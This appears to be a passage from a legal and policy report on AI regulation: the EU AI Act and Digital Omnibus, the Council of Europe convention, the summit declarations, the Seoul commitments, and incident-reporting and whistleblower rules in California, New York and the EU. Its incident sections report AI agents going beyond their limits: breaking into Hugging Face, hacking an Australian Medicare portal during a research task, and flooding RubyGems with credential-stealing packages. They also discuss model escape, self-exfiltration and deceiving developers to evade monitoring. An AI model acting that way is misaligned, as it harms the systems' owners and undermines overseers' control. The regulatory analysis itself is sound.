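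*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* also criticises the Act from an outcome-centred position, arguing that it lacks a risk-benefit analysis, relies little on empirical evidence and doesn't classify risks case by case. For example, a hiring system that ranks 20 applicants a year for a family bakery is on the same high-risk list as one that ranks 20 million. This criticism would probably support fewer duties for the bakery's system, while Kaminski and Selbst's argument suggests examining more than the software in both cases.

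### The case for the hybrid

The simplest defence of regulating AI through product law is that the EU had no obvious alternative. Article 114 gave it the power to write a product law for AI, and a general law on algorithmic rights would have needed a legal basis that the treaties don't clearly provide. The Act also leaves the GDPR and equality law in place, so people keep any claims they have under those laws.

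Product rules can also protect people who would never complain. The Act's high-risk list covers software that targets job advertisements, so the maker must check it for bias before selling it, even if women who aren't shown an advertisement never find out. If an authority finds a fault, it can require the maker to fix the fault for everyone, which the tribunals in the Robodebt scandal couldn't do.

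This defence depends on the authorities, because self-assessment by makers is much less reassuring when authorities are not ready to check it. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would act as their single contact point, although the deadline had been August 2025.

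The Act could have given a rejected applicant a stronger remedy while keeping its product-safety structure. Parliament's version would have let her go to court if the authority mishandled her complaint, and that right was compatible with CE marking.

### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives two main reasons for delaying those rules: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. It says this made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

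| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay applies to the part of the Act that deals most with individual decisions, but not to the part aimed at frontier models. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, isn't in the postponed chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in that chapter. Someone rejected by a hiring system today will probably have to rely on older laws for an explanation.

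The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A maker could start selling its hiring software in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk rules for as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so the applicant in the benefits case could wait almost four more years for the rules to apply.

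The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The component's intended purpose, which its maker decides, must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. For example, software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would count, but software that predicts which floor the lift should wait on generally wouldn't, unless its failure could endanger someone.

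The Act will apply less directly to AI in machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that requirements for this AI will come through the separate machinery regulation because the EU wanted to avoid overlap. The details don't exist yet. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that manufacturers can rely on relevant standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

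The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the delay will ensure that standards and support are ready, and machinery rules will provide an equivalent level of health and safety. It also describes stronger powers for the AI Office, including on-site inspections of the AI systems it supervises.

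EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, called the package a rollback and blamed pressure from industry and the German government for the machinery change. These groups aren't satisfied by the promise of equivalent health and safety, because machinery law wasn't designed to deal with bias, surveillance or a worker's ability to challenge a decision. They also object that bodies protecting fundamental rights will have to get documents through market surveillance authorities, and that makers who declare a system not to be high-risk no longer have to publish their reasons. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment, but worries that organisations will copy in a data protection assessment and skip the rest.

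The institutions have a point about readiness, since duties would have been hard to enforce without standards or inspectors. EDRi replies that the Commission could have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. Readiness also does little to justify hiding a maker's reasons for exempting itself, which would take almost no effort to publish.

The Omnibus did add one protection that individuals can use. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports the Commission's statement that people can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. EDRi accepted that the harm is severe but criticised the ban as rushed and worried that loose wording could lead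 companies to block lawful material.

### Enforcement against model providers

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers include evaluating models, restricting access to the EU market and imposing fines. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

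The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one of which asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

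By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, also describes an open letter from three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The maker of the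 hiring system assesses itself too, but a market surveillance authority can test its software with a few thousand old job applications. Checking a developer's claim that its model can't help with a large cyberattack takes rarer skills and much more computing power.

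## The Council of Europe convention and the AI summit declarations

The EU AI Act covers AI sold or used in the EU, but governments have also tried to agree on AI rules among more countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drafted an AI treaty about people's rights. Governments at four summits between 2023 and 2026 issued declarations, which at first dealt mainly with large-scale risk. The declarations have no legal force, but at the second summit companies promised to withhold a model altogether if they couldn't make it safe enough, which is a stronger commitment than any in the treaty.

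### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It aims to keep all activities in the life of an AI system "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The treaty creates no new human rights, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). It requires countries to make sure that existing rights remain effective when an AI system is involved.

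The treaty sets out seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept them general so that each country could fit them into its own legal system. The article on accountability is a single sentence and doesn't specify who is accountable to whom.

Article 14, on remedies, is more precise. Countries must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. Affected people must get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to an authority. Each country decides what "substantially" means, so a dispute like the one in *SCHUFA*, over how heavily a bank relied on a score, could be decided differently in different countries.

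Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. The explanatory report gives human review as an example, carried out before or after the decision by someone with the training and authority to do it. Countries must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Article 16 is closer to the safety researcher's method. Countries must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, taking account of their severity and probability. Where appropriate, they must require tests before a system's first use and consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must also assess whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The drafters drew on the first summit's declaration, but the treaty addresses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it doesn't set a level of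 risk that a country must refuse to accept.

### Companies, national security and research

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a country must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each country must declare its choice.

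Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. If both countries ratify, Article 14 would cover a private bank that scores borrowers in Oslo but not necessarily one in Kyiv. The EU declared that it would apply them through the AI Act, but two months later it postponed the Act's main high-risk rules to December 2027.

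The choice was a compromise, reportedly because the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text didn't treat public and private actors alike. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who was represented in the EU's negotiating delegation, warned that the provisions were so general that countries would apply them inconsistently.

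Defenders can answer that a treaty without the United States would have missed most frontier developers. The explanatory report says that countries must address risks from private actors, though they can choose how, and that the drafters expect countries that choose other measures to change their approach over time. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it. So far the concession has achieved little, because the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

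Countries don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, although they must still respect international human rights law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence. Someone who cares about accountability will object that people are especially unlikely to find out when a secret surveillance system has judged them. For those more worried about catastrophe, the problem is that the exemption could exclude much of what governments do about the gravest risks, since governments often treat biological weapons and large cyberattacks as matters of national security. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, as well as dual-use systems when their purpose has nothing to do with national security.

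The treaty also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception matters for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which began as a test, but it isn't clear that breaking into a company's servers would count as interfering with anyone's human rights.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

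By late October 2026, the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

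The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months. On the database's figures, only the EU, which isn't a member, had ratified it, so four more ratifications were needed. Even if all four had arrived in the last days of October, the treaty would have entered into force only on 1 February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026. There is also no record of compliance to examine, because a country's first report is due within two years of the treaty taking effect for it.

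### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the declaration, which warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted by the Institute of Export & International Trade). ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a summary from a British industry body, lists deliberate misuse and loss of control as the main dangers, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

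The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) only partly contrasts with the treaty, since its opening paragraph refers to human rights. The declaration gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be transparent and accountable about their plans, but it didn't create a forum that could question them.

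At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a joint statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that they agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks", such as a model helping someone acquire chemical weapons or evading human oversight. They wanted to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the Seoul summit but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

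Sixteen companies signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating when it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If it couldn't keep the risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK Government. Under the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies were supposed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. They also promised to report publicly on what they did, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

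The "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" by the time it met in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement acknowledged the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul but was mostly about access, jobs and energy use, and it contained no shared thresholds.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government's reason was nearly the opposite. It said the statement was unclear about global governance in practice and didn't adequately address national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

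The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions risk, harm, safety or human rights. Daily Sabah (*Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

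Catastrophic risk therefore rose to the top of the agenda and disappeared from the declarations within 28 months. The wider membership probably explains part of this. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text have no frontier developer and may care more about affordable access to AI than about thresholds for models they don't make. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 must have mattered too. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the result as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the hazards seem less theoretical.

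### Binding duties and specific promises

| | Framework Convention | Summit declarations | Seoul company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Countries that ratify, once it is in force | Nobody legally | Nobody legally, though 20 companies made the promise |
| What counts as harm | Interference with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Catastrophic harm at Bletchley, severe risks at Seoul, no comparable category at Paris or New Delhi | Severe risks, with thresholds that each company sets |
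| Who can complain | Affected people, to a national authority | No formal procedure | No formal procedure |
| What happens on breach | Negotiation between countries; national oversight bodies can use whatever powers they have | Criticism | Criticism |
| Who took part in the drafting | Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other countries, with 68 observers from civil society and industry | Governments, led by the host | The British and South Korean governments and the companies |

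The treaty's drafting was less open than one might expect from the number of observers. From early 2023, reportedly at American request, only governments that might sign the treaty took part in drafting it, and civil society groups protested. These groups could still comment in the full committee, but they had no assured chance to comment at the summits. Six days before the New Delhi summit opened, for example, EU governments received a revised draft in a restricted document, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

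The treaty's duties are binding but loose. Countries must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough may not have to change anything. The Seoul commitments include a more specific promise to withhold a model, but it has no legal force of its own.

### The treaty and the summit texts in the two cases

The treaty suits the benefits case well. The agency is a public authority, so no declaration about private companies can exempt it, and the explanatory report names welfare benefits as an example of a use countries should consider. If the applicant's country ratified the treaty, it would have to ensure that she could get enough information to contest her score, could complain to an authority and had effective procedural safeguards.

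She might still struggle to use the treaty. Article 14 provides for remedies for violations of human rights, and a misread bank statement isn't obviously one. She could argue that the refusal affected her right to a fair hearing, which the European Court of Human Rights has applied to disputes over welfare benefits. But that court can't hear complaints under the treaty, so she would depend on her own country's courts and oversight bodies. The summit declarations don't provide for any comparable remedies.

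In the release case, the treaty's effect depends on where the company is. A country that made Norway's choice would have to apply the duties on risk assessment and testing to the company, while one that made Ukraine's could rely on weaker measures. An attack that shut down hospitals would threaten the right to life, so the risk would probably be relevant under Article 16. But regulators in both countries would have to decide for themselves whether a 1 in 1,000 chance was acceptable.

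The Seoul commitments require the company to answer that question, and its answer determines what it must do. If it sets the limit at 1 in 500 a year, it can release the model without the precaution. At 1 in 1,500, it must buy the precaution, which lowers the chance to 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 5,000, it must withhold the model unless it finds a better precaution. The commitments let the company choose any of these limits, after taking advice from its home government "as appropriate".

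The hospital couldn't sue the company for breaking the promise it made at the summit, but could show a jury the company's published framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

### Whether companies kept the Seoul promises

Many companies missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the Paris summit that companies had fallen short of their promises. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight. Six had published nothing of the kind, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device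 AI.

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The Seoul commitments did not require companies to meet aviation standards, so these percentages don't measure compliance with them. SaferAI, which carried out the audit, also used a benchmark that its own researchers had helped to develop. It graded what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document would get a low score.

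The result for risk tolerance is more damaging, because setting a threshold for intolerable risk was the core of the promise. Every company scored below 25%. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most companies also avoided committing to major steps such as a pause by using phrases like "may consider". Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so they could become less careful along with the rest of the industry without breaking their own rules. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

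The audit includes a partial defence of the companies, which is that AI risk management is young and some flexibility is sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work. But a company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor had already accepted each of those practices, so it is hard to call them impossible.

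Some evidence also suggests that frameworks change what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as sets of "if-then commitments", under which a test result triggers a safeguard, and reports that developers have applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is less encouraging about voluntary promises in general, citing a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting a model's parameters from theft. In the release case, someone who stole the parameters could bypass any filter on the company's own service.

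Governments didn't finish their part of the work either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds, although ministers had wanted proposals before the Paris summit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that one company's safeguards protect the public less if a competitor doesn't adopt similar ones, and that thresholds are often so hard to compare or audit that both companies can claim to be equally safe. It proposes common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological risks and automated AI research. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories from around the world, wants governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits.

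The best argument for the Seoul commitments may be that legislators have since built on them. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Both add the outside authority that the Seoul commitments lacked. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California, and it would be difficult to fine a company for not pausing if its framework says only that it "may consider" a pause.

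## Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Outsiders can judge whether a company kept a safety promise only if they know what it did. People from both traditions therefore support rules that require developers to publish safety information, report incidents to a regulator and let employees reveal problems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives both kinds of reason in its findings, which state that transparency can advance accountability and that prompt reports help the government respond to emerging risks.

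A lawyer mostly wants incident reports as evidence. The hospital in the release case can't sue the developer until it knows whose model the attacker used, and an incident report might reveal this. To have standing, which is the right to bring a particular case, a claimant usually also has to show that she suffered harm, and she can't do that if nobody has told her about it. A report also identifies a company that has to answer for what happened.

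A safety researcher wants early warning, especially of failures that a single company is unlikely to see. Suppose an agent escapes its controls once in every 10 million runs. A developer that does a million runs has about a 10% chance of seeing an escape. Among ten such developers, the chance that at least one sees an escape is about 63%. If they share what they find, that developer can warn the others, which is useful even if the escape harmed nobody.

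### What developers must publish

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

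The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or their own cybersecurity, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

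SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may exclude the attack in the release case. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model throughout, even a $1 trillion attack may fall outside the definition, and the company wouldn't have to publish anything about the danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same gap. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Act to match California's law more closely, does require companies to describe "in detail" how they handle risk. They must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay for the office that supervises them. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* notes that Connecticut's law imposes no public disclosure duties on frontier developers.

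The EU gives its regulator more information than California does, but may give the public less. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That may suit a safety researcher if the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports. A victim's lawyer would probably prefer California's approach, because it lets her read the documents without anyone's permission.

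### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
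- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

New York uses the same definition. The EU AI Act instead requires reports of "serious incidents", which Latham & Watkins divides into four outcomes, including infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

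| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
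| Connecticut | No duty to report incidents | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment; under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
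| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers, to market surveillance authorities | The same, without the cybersecurity category | 2 to 15 days | Fines under national law |

In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but both states' penalties apply only to large developers.

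Only the EU definition covers violations of rights. If the scoring system in the benefits case systematically rejected disabled applicants, its provider might have to report this once the high-risk rules apply. Neither American law would require a report, however many people it wrongly rejected.

The American definition doesn't suit safety researchers either. If a foreign government stole the model in the release case, the company would have no incident to report until the theft led to death or injury, when a report would be much less useful as a warning.

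The EU definition has different problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. On a literal reading, OpenAI had nothing to report when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects.

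The Commission tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. One of their examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The institute infers that a breach can count whether the model is the attacker or the target. This reading is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the Code would bind a court.

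The duty also may not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. An internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part. The institute argues that their involvement brought the whole attack within the duty, because the duty applies even when a model contributes only indirectly.

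OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials.

The two aims differ most clearly over near misses. If nobody was harmed, there is no victim to bring a claim, but safety researchers may learn almost as much from a near miss as from a disaster. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a report under the Code should include any data on near misses that is probably connected to the incident. It isn't clear that a near miss alone requires a report. The institute wants the AI Office to require one when a near miss shows that a model poses a materially higher systemic risk.

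### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, which may be the first known case of its kind, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released.

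The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It made the server carry out its instructions, then read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

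OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notification on 10 September to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

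SB 53 was in force but probably didn't require a report. Nobody was killed or injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The deception category fits poorly too, because the agent got around the Australian government's controls, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act probably wouldn't have required a report either, had it been in force. Connecticut has no reporting duty.

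The EU's reporting duty might have applied if the hack was a serious cybersecurity breach. But the agent was internal, the damage was small, and nobody has reported that a model on the EU market took part, so the argument that the duty applied is weaker than it was for Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office.

If the hack had met every definition and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, New York's deadline would have been 15 August, the Code's 17 August and California's 27 August. OpenAI's email to Australia came two weeks after California's deadline. OpenAI might have argued that, under California's law, it hadn't "discovered" the incident until it had checked the facts. That argument would be harder in New York, where the 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.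 The Code also expects an initial report while some information is still missing.

None of these reports would have gone to Australia. Each law requires the developer to report to that law's regulator, and none requires it to tell the owner of a computer that its agent has broken into. California can pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but its statute doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU can share confidential information with some foreign regulators but doesn't have to. Services Australia needed the warning most, because it had to fix the portal and, as the victim, only it could decide whether to make a claim. Both framings therefore support a duty to notify the victim directly.

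The institute has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would make any autonomous cyberattack by a model reportable, even if it did no harm. They would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under these amendments, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare hack to California by 27 August.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would still not have shortened the first 54 days, when the hack went undetected. OpenAI found the hack because it chose to review billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that didn't do such a review might never have found it, so the institute would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

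### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. In June 2024 a group of mostly current and former OpenAI staff warned in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the letter, including this warning, in its analysis of SB 1047. A lawyer can call an employee with such knowledge as a witness, and a safety researcher may learn from her about a failed test that the company left out of its summary.

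SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

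If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations.

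The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contains similar protections, which took effect in October 2026. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a model escaping its developer's control. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer, but the attorney general can also seek a court order against the company.

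New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The omission matters less because the state's labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect more people, including current and former employees and contractors in any kind of job. They could report a danger to public safety, public health or national security to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, without having to show that it might kill 50 people. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days, and could get their job back with double back pay.

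The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities, and sometimes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. If she is penalised afterwards, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. However, she must be reporting a breach of EU law, so a danger that the AI Act doesn't prohibit may not qualify, whereas under SB 53 a sufficiently serious danger is enough.

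Suppose an OpenAI safety employee had wanted to warn the Australian government in late August. SB 53 wouldn't have protected her for telling it or a journalist, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. Even a report to California's attorney general would have qualified only if she reasonably believed that the company had violated SB 53 or that its activities posed a catastrophic risk, and one hack of a statistics portal is weak evidence of either. She could more safely have used California's general whistleblower law to report suspected illegal hacking to American authorities. The federal bill's lower threshold would help, but the bill wouldn't protect a report to the Australian government either.

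### Secret reports and lawsuits

Researchers and lawyers also want different things to happen to a report once a regulator has it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislators reasoned that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unfixed vulnerability secret for a few weeks, but a much weaker one for permanently withholding the whole report, especially from the people it concerns.

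California will publish only anonymised totals from incident reports, starting in 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. A hospital that suspected a model's involvement in an attack couldn't get the developer's report from either state. Neither state's law lets a victim sue over a missing report, but the hospital could still sue under ordinary law. A judge could then order the developer to produce its documents, because an exemption from a public records law doesn't make a document inadmissible in court. However, the hospital would first need some other reason to suspect that developer.

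A safety researcher might accept this secrecy or want more of it. If, as Ramakrishnan argues, liability discourages companies from looking for risks, they will be even less willing to look when a report could help someone sue them. The Code of Practice cautiously addresses this problem by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The institute also discusses a safe harbour that would protect developers from sanctions if they reported an incident.

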